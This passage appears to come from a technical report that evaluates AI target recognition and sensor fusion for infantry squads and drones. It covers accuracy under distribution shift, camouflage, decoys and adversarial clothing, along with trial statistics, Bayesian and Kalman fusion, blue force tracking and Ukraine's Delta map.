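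Software can assign finer labels where the difference is visible, but these are harder to get right. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) finds that camouflaged vehicles photographed from close up are still easy to see, and that the main difficulty is telling similar types apart. Similarly, it is easier to detect a person than to tell whether they have a rifle, which is thin and may be half hidden by an arm. Software can also only choose among the labels its makers gave it, so if its classes are "rifle" and "no rifle", it has to put a man with a tripod into one of them.

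Hostile intent is different because a higher-resolution image would not reveal it. A shepherd with a rifle and a fighter with a rifle may look identical in every frame, so an annotator who labelled one of them "hostile" would be guessing or using information from outside the image. A network trained on such labels would learn whatever visible features correlated with them, perhaps clothing or age, and would give confident scores based on those features.

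Only some signs of surrender are visible. Software could learn to label raised hands, which might be useful as a warning against firing. But people also surrender by calling out or laying down their weapons, some are too badly wounded to do either, and someone may raise their hands to shield their eyes from a drone's light. Civilian status is mostly not visible, since many fighters wear no uniform and many civilians wear surplus military clothing. A detector of armed people could identify every weapon correctly and still flag civilians, such as farmers who own guns.

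### Results on infrared and drone images

Although Venkat and Anjali studied civilian searches, their study is among the most informative recent ones for squads with small drones. They kept whole blocks of recordings, or whole locations, out of training, fixed the thresholds before testing, and reported false alarms along with recall.

| Detector | Images | People found | False alarms per frame |
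|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny two-stage system | Thermal, from drones | 10% | 0.19 |
| YOLO11n | Thermal, from drones | 55% | 0.14 |
| YOLO11n | Colour, mountain searches | 45% | 0.87 |
| YOLO11n with a second check on the ground | Colour, mountain searches | 54% | 0.64 |

On the thermal images, YOLO11n missed nearly half the people, but about 94 percent of its detections were correct. The images averaged about four people each, which raises this percentage, called precision, a great deal, because any detection on an empty hillside would be false.

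For the last row, the drone would send its 16 most promising image patches to a larger model on the ground for rescoring. This raised recall by about 9 percentage points compared with using YOLO11n's own scores for the same patches. The researchers planned that comparison before the run but calculated the gain's margin of error only afterwards. The gain looks real, but the fall in false alarms could be chance. The patches come to about 154 kilobytes per frame, or 2.5 megabits per second at two frames a second, which is a heavy load for a squad's radio under jamming. At that frame rate, 0.64 false alarms per frame would mean about 77 a minute. Many of these may be repeated detections of the same object, such as a rock. Software that linked detections across frames could merge them into one alert, so a soldier would see fewer. The researchers have not yet measured this reduction, although it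 matters more to the soldier than the per-frame count.

They also flew a drone over a trail and checked whether a walker was among YOLO11n's 16 best guesses. From 117 metres up, the walker was among them in only 2 percent of frames when the software shrank the whole picture to its usual input size. When it cut the full-resolution picture into 24 tiles and searched each one, the figure rose to 92 percent, but this took 24 times as much computing. The walker was also wearing red on pale gravel, whereas soldiers who don't want to be seen wear dull colours and keep still. When someone in ordinary clothes kept still, lying in the open, sitting by a tree or half under branches, the best version of YOLO11n had that person among its 16 guesses in at most 7.5 percent of samples.

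The tiny two-stage system ran on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, at up to 16 frames a second. At two frames a second in a power-saving mode, the whole board drew about 2.6 watts, of which recognition used only 0.28 watts. The idle board alone drew 2.28 watts, more than half of what a rifleman's equipment uses on average. The researchers did not run the far better YOLO11n on the board. It needs about eleven times as much arithmetic per thermal frame, but they found that arithmetic was a poor predictor of power, so its power use can't be reliably estimated from that figure.

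Published scores for vehicles can be close to perfect. Safdar and colleagues trained a modified YOLO model with 7 million adjustable values on US Army thermal videos of four kinds of vehicle at distances of 1 to 2.5 kilometres. It reached an mAP of 99.6 percent on other images from the same distances, but only 37.7 percent at 3 kilometres, a distance not included in its training. At that distance, about 70 percent of its "tank" labels were correct, compared with 28 percent of its "pickup" labels. The model processed an image in 4.5 milliseconds, but it ran on a data-centre graphics processor too large for a soldier to carry.

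Safdar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure accuracy against the false alarm rate. Their videos show vehicles driving in circles in a desert, so the results give little idea of how often the model would classify a boulder as a tank during a long night with no tank in view.

Vision-language models learn from pictures and text together and answer questions in words. They can name objects they were not trained to find, but are poor at locating them in a scene. In *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models*, Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues (2025) therefore used a separate detector to draw boxes around military vehicles and applied several vision-language models to name what was in the boxes.

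Thermal images cause these models more trouble. *ThermEval* (Shrivastava, Goel and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on tasks that included counting people in street scenes. On the harder of two image collections, human annotators were off by an average of 1.73 people per image. The largest version of InternVL 3, one of the better general models, was off by 2.93, and a smaller version often answered "11" when it could not count the people. SAM-3, a model built to outline objects, was off by only 2.07 at about a fortieth of the size. Extra training on thermal images reduced the error of another model, Qwen-VL 2.5, from 3.55 to 1.85, almost the human level.

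Stronger models have come out since, so these results are better evidence for the value of training on thermal images than for the limits of the technology. Counting is also a lenient test, because a missed man and a goat labelled "person" cancel out in the total. The retrained version of Qwen-VL 2.5 has about 8 billion adjustable values, some 3,000 times as many as YOLO11n. A squad would probably have to run a model that large on a vehicle or at headquarters and send it images over the radio.

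### The Army's squad drones and BAE's vehicle tool

Far less is public about the accuracy of the systems that armies are trying out. The US Army's main effort for squads comes from its C5ISR Center, which researches sensors and communications. Since 2019 the centre has worked with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on small drones that search an area, detect targets and autonomously follow the most important ones. Soldiers of the 1st Armored Division tried the system at Project Convergence Capstone 5, the exercise in California, where forward observers used it to search for threats beyond their line of sight. Lafontaine quotes Sergeant Brian Ward, the squad leader who liked the system, as saying the drone was "circling and tracking" people as they moved.

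That is evidence that the parts work together, from search pattern to phone map, but the article gives no error rates. Even high precision on a military training range would need careful interpretation, because most people and vehicles there are military, whereas the share of real targets in an inhabited town would be much lower.

BAE Systems, a British arms company, has built a tool for armoured vehicles that it calls ATR, with the A standing for "aided". According to Breaking Defense's *BAE to debut AI-powered target recognition on Bradley, AMPVs* (2025), BAE trains the model on images from its own battlefield simulator. This saves a great deal of labelling because the simulator already has the position of every tank it draws. However, simulated images can differ from real ones in ways that matter. The simulator also provided images of targets from the side, which is how the crew of a Bradley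 fighting vehicle and infantry on foot see them. The Army's existing training images mostly showed targets from above, as a drone sees them.

BAE planned to show the tool on Bradleys at Fort Hood, Texas, in January 2026, and on another armoured vehicle, the AMPV, at an exercise starting the same month. The company had no Army contract for the tool at the time. Don Widener, a technology chief at BAE, said soldiers with such help always beat soldiers without it in tests. Comparing the two groups is the right kind of test, but Widener gave no numbers of soldiers, targets or errors, and his company is selling the tool. The same article reports that other recognition software, which the Army had tried in its Ivy Sting experiments, had identified one target. The division's commander hoped it would learn to tell several apart.

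In 2026 the C5ISR Center supplied units in the Middle East with prototype recognition software on small computers, to help them spot incoming drones with the cameras they already had, according to The Express Tribune's *US Army tests AI-powered targeting system to counter drones in Middle East* (2026). An official at the centre said the software processed "feeds from multiple types of UAS", the military term for drones, which suggests that some of the pictures also came from drones. Soldiers' feedback was positive. An engineer said that in exercises in the United States, even expert air defence gunners had struggled to follow several drones at once without AI. This explains why the Army wants the software but does not measure how well it works. The Army withheld the units, dates and types of threat because its adversaries are trying to evade such defences, and the article gives no figures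 for missed drones or for birds labelled as drones.

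## Why recognition gets worse in the field and what testing can show

Most published scores for recognition software come from test images that resemble the training images, but a squad rarely works in such familiar conditions. The software in its drone may have been trained on summer footage of one training area, taken with one model of camera. The squad may need it in November, in another country, after the supplier has switched to a cheaper camera. Engineers call such a difference between training and use a distribution shift. Even a small shift can reduce accuracy. The thermal vehicle detector that Safdar and colleagues built lost more than half its accuracy when the vehicles were half a kilometre further away than any in its training images.

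### Changes of season, place and camera

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) separates shifts in the inputs from shifts in the labels. Snow, winter clothing or a new camera shifts the inputs by changing how a person looks in the image. Thermal cameras can show hot objects as white or black, so a detector trained only on white-hot images gets inverted ones when a soldier switches the setting. A label shift is harder to notice because each object looks the same as before and only the mix changes. When a unit moves from a trench line to a town where few people are armed, for example, the base rate of armed people falls, which lowers the detector's precision.

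Three studies from 2026 measured how much performance can drop when inputs differ from the training data. Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, trained a vehicle detector on three collections of thermal drone images and tested it on two others. One looked much like the training images. The other came from drones flying at 5 to 20 metres, compared with the 40 to 120 metres typical of the training flights, so the vehicles appeared larger and at a different angle.

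In *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) trained 35 detectors to find two kinds of small mine lying on the ground. They used colour images of replicas in Italy for training and images from the United States for testing. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained networks on radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle on sandstone and bare soil, then tested whether they could identify the vehicles at a factory, in a town and in woodland. Squads don't carry this sort of radar, but the experiment isolates one cause of failure unusually well.

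| Study | Measure | Familiar conditions | New conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eker and colleagues, thermal drone images | mAP, strict box matching | 63.3 | 50.8 (similar views), 25.6 (much lower flights) |
| Lekhak and colleagues, best detector in Italy | mAP | 90.8 | 47.0 |
| Lekhak and colleagues, best detector in the United States | mAP | 88.0 | 79.9 |
| Shaya, radar images | Percentage labelled correctly | 96.8 | 22.8 |

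The new images may have been harder, which would lower a score without any shift. Eker and colleagues also retrained their detector with real thermal images from each new setting, which helps separate the two explanations. On the same test images, the scores rose to 67.5 and 52.3. Unfamiliarity therefore seems to account for about 27 of the 38 points lost on the low flights.

All 35 mine detectors were less accurate in the United States than in Italy, but the size of the drop varied widely. An army that chose by the Italian scores would have picked a detector that lost nearly half its accuracy. The most robust detector, RF-DETR-Large, was also the slowest. It processed 22 images a second on a data-centre processor, compared with 401 for the detector that scored best in Italy. That slowness is a drawback for soldiers, who have to carry the battery that powers the equipment.

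Some detectors failed in a way that a user would not notice. The largest version of a detector called D-FINE found 76 percent of the mines in Italy and 36 percent in the United States, while its precision rose from 91 to 98 percent. A soldier using it there would see few marks, nearly all of them correct, and have no hint that it was missing almost two thirds of the mines.

Shaya's experiment shows one way such failures arise. A network learns whatever separates the classes in its training images, and the surrounding ground may distinguish vehicle types nearly as well as the vehicles themselves. Shaya blacked out the vehicles and trained networks on the background alone. The networks identified the right type in 76 percent of images from the training scenes, but in only 7 percent from new scenes. Limiting the images to the vehicle and a little surrounding ground raised a network's accuracy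 in new scenes from 22.8 to 30.8 percent. The background had therefore reduced accuracy, but this explains only a small part of the drop between training scenes and new ones.

Accuracy also fell as the viewing angle moved further from those in the training data. With the amount of training data held fixed, accuracy averaged 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away and 26 percent when it was 45 degrees away. A drone climbing or descending near a target can change the angle by that much within seconds.

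### Partial cover

Soldiers and vehicles in the field are usually partly hidden. Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, covered parts of photographs of 18 types of military vehicle with grey shapes and asked vision-language models to name the type. One model got 81 percent right on uncovered pictures. Its accuracy fell by 22 percentage points when six solid bars hid about 80 percent of the picture, and by 60 points when thin streaks resembling rain hid the same share.

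How cover is spread out can therefore matter more than how much there is. A tank half behind a barn still shows a whole turret or row of wheels, while driving snow breaks up the view of every part. The gap is too large to dismiss, even though grey shapes are a crude stand-in for weather and the researchers ran each test only once.

### Objects outside the training classes

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) notes that a conventional classifier has to give every input one of the labels it was trained on. If it was trained only on tanks, trucks and cars, it will label a combine harvester as one of the three. Researchers call this the open-set problem.

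The confidence score often gives no warning. Many networks compute a raw score z for each class and then convert the raw scores into percentages that add up to 100:

confidence in class k = e^(z_k) / (sum of e^(z_j) over all classes j).

If a clear picture of a truck gets raw scores of 10 for truck, 7 for tank and 6 for car, the formula gives 94 percent for truck. The harvester matches nothing well and gets 4, 1 and 0, but the formula still gives 94 percent for truck because it depends only on the gaps between the scores. YOLO-type detectors usually score each class separately, so they can give the harvester a low score in every class, but an object that shares enough features with a truck can still score high. Rescaling the scores, the usual fix for overconfidence, doesn't help much if the images used to set the rescaling contained no harvesters.

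*Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) focuses on objects that belong to none of the known classes but resemble one so closely that the software accepts them with high confidence. A battlefield example would be an ambulance built on the chassis of a troop carrier, if the known classes included only the troop carrier.

### Too little real data

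Labelled thermal images of military objects are scarce, which Safdar and colleagues attribute to confidentiality. Developers therefore often start with models trained on civilian photographs. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* tested how well these models perform on 3,316 frames from a European defence project called STORE, recorded at a military site in France and a test facility in Norway. The frames are not public, so no public model could have trained on them.

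No detector reached an average precision of 30 percent, even when a box needed an intersection over union of only 0.5 to count as a hit. Some of the shortfall is a technicality, since the detectors often left a tank's gun barrel outside the box. Object size made a bigger difference. Every unmodified model scored at least 58 percent under a stricter rule on people who covered more than about 96 by 96 pixels, but no model exceeded 10 percent on objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels seen from the air. The man behind the squad leader's garden wall covers 10 by 20 pixels, which puts him in the smaller size range.

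Simulated images are the other common substitute, and BAE uses them for its vehicle tool. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) warns that models trained on simulated radar images do poorly on real measurements when the two differ too much. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026), a review by Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues from Dutch and Swedish defence institutes, is more favourable. It cites work in which adding a large set of simulated military vehicles to a small set of real images improved detection. It also recommends using simulation to find weaknesses, because a tester can change one thing at a time, such as fog density, and see when the detector starts to fail.

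As a compromise, Eker and colleagues used image-generating software to turn colour photographs from the new settings into artificial thermal images. Adding these to the training set recovered at most 9 of the 17 points that real thermal images gained in the similar setting, and at most 15 of the 27 in the very different one. Also adding greyscale copies of the photographs raised the best results to about 12 and 16 points. With images from one of the generators, the detector did worse than with no extra data, because that generator sometimes moved the vehicles, leaving their labels on empty road.

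### Camouflage, decoys and printed patterns

An enemy can also cause a shift on purpose with camouflage, which mostly leads to misses and wrong labels. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* trained a detector on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles. Its mAP was 86.6 percent on similar vehicles and 56.8 percent on camouflaged ones. Branches and leaves lowered the score most, followed by netting, mainly because they hid the features that distinguish similar types. Adding artificially camouflaged vehicles to the training images raised the score to 69.9 percent. Drawing black bars across the training images instead raised it to 62.6 percent, so nearly half of the gain came from training on partly hidden vehicles.

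Decoys cause false alarms. A good decoy is an extreme case of the problem Chen and colleagues describe, because it is an object outside the target class that was built to resemble the class as closely as possible. A convincing decoy should get a confident label, so a confident label is not evidence that the target is real. A soldier has to look for signs that may not be in the picture, such as whether the vehicle moves or leaves tracks.

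Printed patterns designed to defeat recognition software cause it to miss targets. *AdvTiles* (2026) reports that in physical tests with pedestrians, patterned clothing defeated person detection more than 90 percent of the time at most viewing angles, while ordinary camouflage clothing had almost no effect. These results depend on the detector and camera, and a pattern visible to a colour camera may not show up in a thermal image. Even so, when the software marks nobody on a street, that is only weak evidence that nobody is there.

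### Remedies

Retraining on images from the place of use has the best evidence. In Eker and colleagues' low-altitude setting, retraining with roughly a thousand local thermal images doubled the score. This is close to a best case, because the added images and the test images came from the same collection. An army may have no such images in the first week of a war.

Later there may be too many images to label easily. *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reports that the company Enabled Intelligence plans to train drone software on 500,000 hours of video from the war. Even at one frame a minute, people or software would have to label 30 million images. Footage from above may also do little to improve recognition through a rifle sight. In the STORE tests, extra training on civilian drone photographs raised one leading detector's score from 18.7 to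 25.8 percent on aerial images but lowered it from 29.7 to 21.9 percent on ground images. All the aerial footage came from France and all the ground footage from Norway, so the test can't fully separate the effect of viewpoint from that of location.

Retraining a network on new images of only some vehicle types can also make it worse at recognising the others. When Shaya gave the network images from a new viewing angle for all but a few vehicle types, its accuracy on those few was 9.0 percent, compared with 22.4 percent when no type had such images. It mostly mistook them for types it had seen from that angle. If an army collects many images of enemy tanks but few of local farm machinery, its network could mislabel more tractors as tanks.

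A second remedy is software that warns when an input looks unfamiliar. A common method compares the features of each new image with those of the training images and raises an alert when they differ too much. It should work best for large changes, such as thick fog or a faulty camera. It works less well for objects that closely resemble a known class. A monitor that checks one image at a time also can't detect a change in the base rate, because every object still looks familiar.

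Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) write in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* that current algorithms perform poorly in open-set conditions. They mention that the software could respond by rejecting doubtful labels or by showing the soldier how uncertain it is. In their virtual-reality test, displaying a simulated estimate of uncertainty did not clearly reduce soldiers' errors in telling friend from enemy.

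Rejecting doubtful labels also throws out some correct ones. Chen and colleagues' method accepts a label only if there is enough evidence for that particular class, instead of whenever the score is high. It substantially reduced confident mistakes about unknown objects while rejecting the same share of known ones. They tested it on birds, aircraft and everyday photographs, so its value for thermal images of soldiers is still unknown. When a label is doubtful, a squad's display should probably keep the box and show a broader label, such as "vehicle" instead of "tank", because removing the box would replace a wrong label with a missed object.

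### What a trial can prove

Suppose a detector has to flag 300 armed people, one at a time, and flags them all. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a system has no failures in 300 trials, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 1 percent. With no failures in 3,000 trials, the bound is about 0.1 percent. A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6 percent.

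In the earlier example, where one person in a hundred was armed, nine in ten flags would be correct only if the detector wrongly flagged no more than one in 940 unarmed people. Proving that would take a trial of about 2,800 unarmed people with no false flags. A detector four times better than required, with one false flag per 4,000 unarmed people, would still have only an even chance of passing. A longer trial that allows a few false flags is less likely to reject a good detector, but it costs more.

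The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, but trials at one site are not. Ten volunteers who each walk past the camera 30 times make 300 runs, but if the detector can pick out a volunteer once, it will probably do so again. Statisticians allow for this with an effective number of trials, n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of runs per person and ρ measures how alike the results for one person are. If ρ is 0.5, the 300 runs are worth about 19 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1 percent to about 14 percent. A test without failures provides no data for estimating ρ, so the testers have to assume a value.

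The problem is worse with video, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Similarly, Shaya kept the official split of the radar images because a random split would have put near-duplicates of the same vehicle in both the training and test sets.

A trial at one site counts as a single test of how the detector copes with new places, however many volunteers take part, because they all share the same soil, weather, buildings and light. To show with 95 percent confidence that the detector fails at no more than one site in ten, an army would need to test it without a failure at 29 sites chosen at random from the places where it might fight. It can't choose sites at random from enemy territory, so it has to pick sites that differ as much as possible and accept that the result rests partly on judgement.

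Errors in the labels used to score detectors can also distort a trial. When Lekhak and colleagues checked the original version of their mine images, they found that the American labels had the two mine types swapped. Correcting this raised the average score of one family of detectors on those images by about 25 points.

Earlier test results may no longer hold after a software update, because retraining can change how the network responds to any image, including those it used to get right. Van Woerden and colleagues retrained the final layer of one model on their images of military vehicles, and its accuracy on clean pictures rose from 55.6 to 88.0 percent. Their measure of robustness to snow, which is relative to clean accuracy, fell from 54 to 36 percent. Multiplying the two gives an average accuracy across all levels of simulated snow of about 30 percent before the update and 32 percent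 after it. Testing only on clean pictures would have shown a gain of 32 points, even though a soldier in a snowstorm might have noticed no improvement.

Armies can make retesting cheaper by running every new version on a large set of recorded images, which catches many old failures that return. The recordings can't test a new camera, though, and changes that affect the camera or the display still need an outdoor trial. Developers who see the results each time will also gradually fit the software to the recordings, so some of the images have to be new and kept from them.

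### Recognition on drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the largest use of recognition software on small drones so far. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper from a Washington research institute, reports that automatic target recognition and navigation assistance are already routine there. УНН's *Без GPS и постоянной связи* (2026) ("Without GPS and a constant link"), from a Ukrainian news agency, describes AI that helps drones recognise targets and correct their course under jamming. Units evidently find the software useful enough to keep using it.

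CSIS is more sceptical about full autonomy. It writes that, "despite the marketing noise", nobody has fielded a small drone that does everything from navigation to attack on its own, though Russia has come closest with a model called the V2U. Later in the same paper, CSIS writes that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems", which appears to contradict this. In a typical strike, according to CSIS, three to six people support each drone, including a pilot and a commander who decides on the attack.

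Soldiers' accounts are enthusiastic. In Martyshchenko's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it. Now without an operator"), a report for Radio Svoboda, a speaker says that the AI puts a square on a target a kilometre away that a person may not even see. This is believable and describes a real advantage, but we can't tell from it how often the AI marks something that isn't a target, such as a bush.

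CSIS gives no measured rate of misses, false alarms or wrong labels for any of this software. A maker's "hit rate" would not substitute for these rates, because a strike can fail through jamming, wind or a dud warhead even after the software has labelled the target correctly. A strike can also succeed without the software recognising anything, if the pilot chose the target and the software only kept the drone pointed at it. To compare hit rates, a buyer would need to know whether they count every drone launched or only those that reached the target area, and whether anyone checked what the drones hit.

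Combat records are also biased. A drone lost to jamming may send back no final images, and units have more reason to share videos of successful strikes. No one routinely records the targets that the software missed, such as a soldier under trees. Equipment also varies. CSIS reports that Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone, so results measured with one camera may not hold for another.

Ukrainian units could still produce useful figures from the video they store. If analysts checked 300 randomly chosen boxes, each on a different object, and found every label correct, they could estimate that at most about 1 percent of labels were wrong for that software, those drones and that part of the front. Measuring misses would take much longer, because someone would have to search the unmarked parts of the video for people and vehicles.

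## Combining reports from several sensors and soldiers

A squad leader who doubts a label can look for a second observation. Another soldier may have a view through the garden gate, a microphone may pick up voices, or a neighbouring squad's drone may have filmed the same wall a minute earlier. Sensor fusion combines such observations into tracks, each a running estimate of one object's position, movement and identity.

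Fusion software first converts all the reports to the same clock and map. It then works out which reports refer to the same object and corrects its estimates of that object's position and identity.

### One clock and one map

A drone reports latitude and longitude. A soldier might report a man 300 metres to the north-east of her, and a set of microphones may give only a direction. To put all three on one map, the software has to know where each sensor was, which way it was pointing and when it made the observation. The heading is often the weakest of these. If it is wrong by an angle θ, a mark at distance d moves sideways by

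shift = d × tan θ.

At 300 metres, a bearing error of 1 degree shifts a target's marked position by about 5 metres, which may place it in the house next door. A small magnetic compass can be off by several degrees near a rifle or a vehicle, and a 5-degree error at that distance shifts the position by 26 metres.

If the drone's heading is wrong, the mark appears in the wrong place on everyone's map. If the squad leader's headset has the heading error instead, the map is right but she alone sees the mark in the wrong place, so she and a soldier beside her may disagree about which window it is on. More reports from the same device don't help, because a constant heading error shifts all of them the same way.

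Delay also makes reported positions less accurate. Someone running at 3 metres per second covers 12 metres in 4 seconds. If the report includes the observation time, the software can move the estimate along the runner's last known course, or at least widen its margin of error. If the network records only when the report arrived, the software will treat the old position as current.

### Matching a report to a track

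Suppose the software is already tracking the man behind the wall and places him 40 metres along the wall from the gate. The standard deviation is 4 metres, so his true position is within 4 metres of the estimate about two times in three. He may move in the two seconds before the next report, so the software adds to the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. Adding 9 raises the variance from 16 to 25 and the standard deviation to 5 metres. A second drone then reports a man at 46 metres, with a standard deviation of 2.5 metres.

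The two positions are 6 metres apart. With errors of 5 and 2.5 metres, the typical gap between two reports of one man would be √(25 + 6.25), or about 5.6 metres, so these could easily be the same man. A report at 60 metres would make the gap 20 metres, more than three and a half times the typical gap, and most systems would start a second track.

Matching is much harder when people stand close together. If two men are 4 metres apart, the report at 46 metres could refer to either. The software can assign it to the nearer track, or weigh both possibilities and move each track part of the way towards it. With either method, it may swap two people whose paths cross. The map would still show a mark on each man, but labels are attached to tracks, so "armed" could pass from a fighter to the neighbour who walked past him.

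### Correcting the position

Once the software has matched the report, it usually updates the position with a Kalman filter, which weighs the prediction and the report by how uncertain each one is. Let x be the predicted position and P its variance, and let z be the reported position and R its variance. Then

K = P / (P + R)

new position = x + K(z − x)

new variance = (1 − K)P.

K is 25 / 31.25, or 0.8. The new position is 40 + 0.8 × 6 = 44.8 metres, and the new variance is 5, which gives a standard deviation of about 2.2 metres. The estimate moves four fifths of the way to the report because the report is more precise than the old estimate. The new estimate is more precise than both. A full filter does the same for speed and the other directions.

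The extra precision is real only if the two errors are independent and each sensor's stated error is accurate. If a drone's stated error is 2.5 metres but its reports are often 10 metres out, the combined track will still look precise even when those reports have pulled it away from the target's true position.

### Correcting the identity

For identity, the software can use Bayes' rule, which is simplest with odds:

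odds after the report = odds before × likelihood ratio.

A report's likelihood ratio is how many times more often it occurs for an armed person than for an unarmed one. The earlier detector flagged 95 percent of armed people and 2 percent of unarmed ones, so a flag has a ratio of 0.95 / 0.02 = 47.5. Where one person in a hundred is armed, the odds start at 1 to 99. After one flag they are 47.5 / 99 = 0.48, which gives the same 32 percent probability as before. Suppose a second, independent sensor flags 80 percent of armed people and 10 percent of unarmed ones, a ratio of 8. If it also flags the man, the odds multiply by 8 to 3.8 and the probability rises to 79 percent.

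If the second sensor looks and does not flag him, that is also evidence. The ratio is then 0.2 / 0.9, or 0.22, and the probability falls from 32 to about 10 percent. A network that passes on only detections omits this correction, so a soldier may never learn that a drone had a clear view and found nothing.

Independence is a strong assumption, because two drones running the same software tend to make the same mistakes. If one labels a rake as a rifle, the other probably will too, so the second flag may have a likelihood ratio not much above 1. A different kind of sensor adds more evidence, as does a soldier who looks for himself before he hears what the software found.

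### One report counted twice

The first drone's flag might reach the squad leader's device twice, once directly and once through a neighbouring platoon whose system forwards it as a new report. The software would then multiply the odds by 47.5 a second time, even though the second report contains no new information about the man.

| Evidence the software counts | Odds that he is armed | Probability shown |
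|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 0.01 | 1% |
| Drone's flag | 0.48 | 32% |
| Drone's flag and second sensor | 3.8 | 79% |
| Drone's flag, counted twice | 22.8 | 96% |
| Drone's flag, counted twice, and second sensor | 182 | 99.5% |

A relayed copy therefore raises the displayed probability more than a real second sensor does. Engineers call this error double counting, rumour propagation or data incest. *Dynamics of Information Diffusion and Social Sensing* (2014) labels as wrong the formula that treats relayed beliefs as independent. *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019) warns that the error eventually spreads overconfident and incorrect beliefs throughout the network.

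The most direct safeguard is to give each observation a label that stays with it when devices forward it, so that a receiver can discard repeats. *Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation* (Funk, Dagan and colleagues, 2023) describes this method, called pedigree tracking, as potentially cumbersome in large networks. The label is also lost when soldiers pass on observations by voice. If one soldier sees the box and says "armed man by the wall" over the radio, and another enters it on his map as a new sighting, the entry has no link to the original detection.

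Some devices exchange conclusions instead of observations. They then have to divide out whatever they already share:

combined odds = odds at A × odds at B / odds from the shared information.

Say device A has both sensors' reports and shows 79 percent, while device B has only the drone's flag and shows 32 percent. They share the base rate and the flag, so multiplying their odds and dividing by the shared odds gives 3.8 × 0.48 / 0.48, which is still 79 percent. Without the division, the result would be 65 percent, because the devices would count the low base rate and the flag twice. Double counting can therefore also make a real threat look less likely. A device can work out what to divide by if it keeps a channel filter, which is a running record of what it and each neighbour have in common.

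Often nobody knows how much information two position estimates share. Covariance intersection is a conservative method for this case that averages the information in the estimates instead of adding it. If each estimate has a standard deviation of 5 metres, the Kalman formula gives a combined standard deviation of 3.5 metres, while covariance intersection gives 5. The 5-metre figure is right if one estimate is a copy of the other and too high if they are independent.

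When certain errors are known to be unrelated, such as those in a target's north and east coordinates, Funk and colleagues' version of covariance intersection recovers some of the lost precision. In one example, the first estimate has variances of 3 and 1 in the two directions and the second has 1 and 4. Ordinary covariance intersection gives combined variances of about 1.6 and 1.5, and their version gives 1 and 1. In a simulation with 16 trackers and 20 targets, their version reduced the average position error by a third. But the simulation gave each tracker its exact position, and soldiers between tall buildings often do not know theirs.

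### Friendly positions and the person without a mark

Armies also share the positions of their own soldiers, which is usually called blue force tracking. A soldier's phone or radio works out its position from satellite signals and transmits it at intervals, and the other devices show it as a blue symbol. This also helps fusion, because a warm shape that coincides with a squad member's symbol is probably that squad member. The symbols have the same errors as any other report. A soldier who walks at 1.4 metres per second and transmits every 30 seconds can be 42 metres from his symbol.

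AFCEA, a military communications association, quoted a member of the Army's tracking effort after the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He said the tracking system helped avoid friendly fire but was not true friend-or-foe identification, because it did not share data in real time. Radios are faster now, but a soldier with a dead battery still doesn't appear on the map, and an ally on a different network may not either.

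An unmarked person may therefore be a friend, but is more likely to be a civilian. Suppose a village holds 30 friendly soldiers, 10 enemy fighters and 160 civilians, and the map shows 27 of the friendly soldiers. Of the 173 unmarked people, 10 are enemies, or about 6 percent. Greitzer and Andrews use a definition of combat identification with three outcomes (friendly, enemy or neutral), and a map of friendly positions can confirm only that someone is friendly.

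*What I don't know can hurt you* found that participants given a description of an unidentified bystander in a war zone were significantly more likely to assume the bystander was an enemy than a civilian. A map that marks every friend could encourage soldiers to assume that unmarked people are enemies. Labeling those people "unknown" would be safer.

There is some evidence that tracking helps small units. In *Blue force tracking for dismounted soldiers*, by Ho, Tombu and colleagues, 36 participants led a section in a computer simulation to support another force under attack. Those with tracking engaged the enemy faster. *An experiment on the utility of blue force tracker* compared missions with and without tracking and found it effective at fire-team level, with no added mental load. That trial involved two section commanders and eight soldiers, too few to show whether tracking prevents rare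 events such as friendly fire.

### Ukraine's Delta

The largest shared picture now in use is Ukraine's Delta, which began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made for soldiers in the Donbas. According to CSIS, it takes in reports from drones, commercial satellites, acoustic sensors, radio-signal detectors, allied intelligence and civilians, who can send sightings through a chatbot. Users get a map in a web browser, with live video and secure messages.

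In *Borrow What Works*, Andreasen (2026) describes how a sighting gets onto the map. He saw parts of the process while assigned to the US-led group that assists Ukraine. An operator watches about thirty live video feeds, chosen from a much larger pool. Avengers, Delta's recognition software, alerts him to a probable vehicle in another crew's video. A person reviews the alert, classifies the object and publishes it to a shared layer of the map, with its coordinates, time, image, source and the name of the user who reported it. Everyone with permission sees the same record and any later corrections.

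This design leaves some of the hardest parts of fusion to people. Whoever publishes the record can check whether the vehicle is already on the map. A tank that drove away an hour ago may still be marked, but the time and source help others recognise an old or repeated report. The design relies on users making these checks very quickly. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*, troops add more than 8 million objects to the map every month, or about 270,000 a day.

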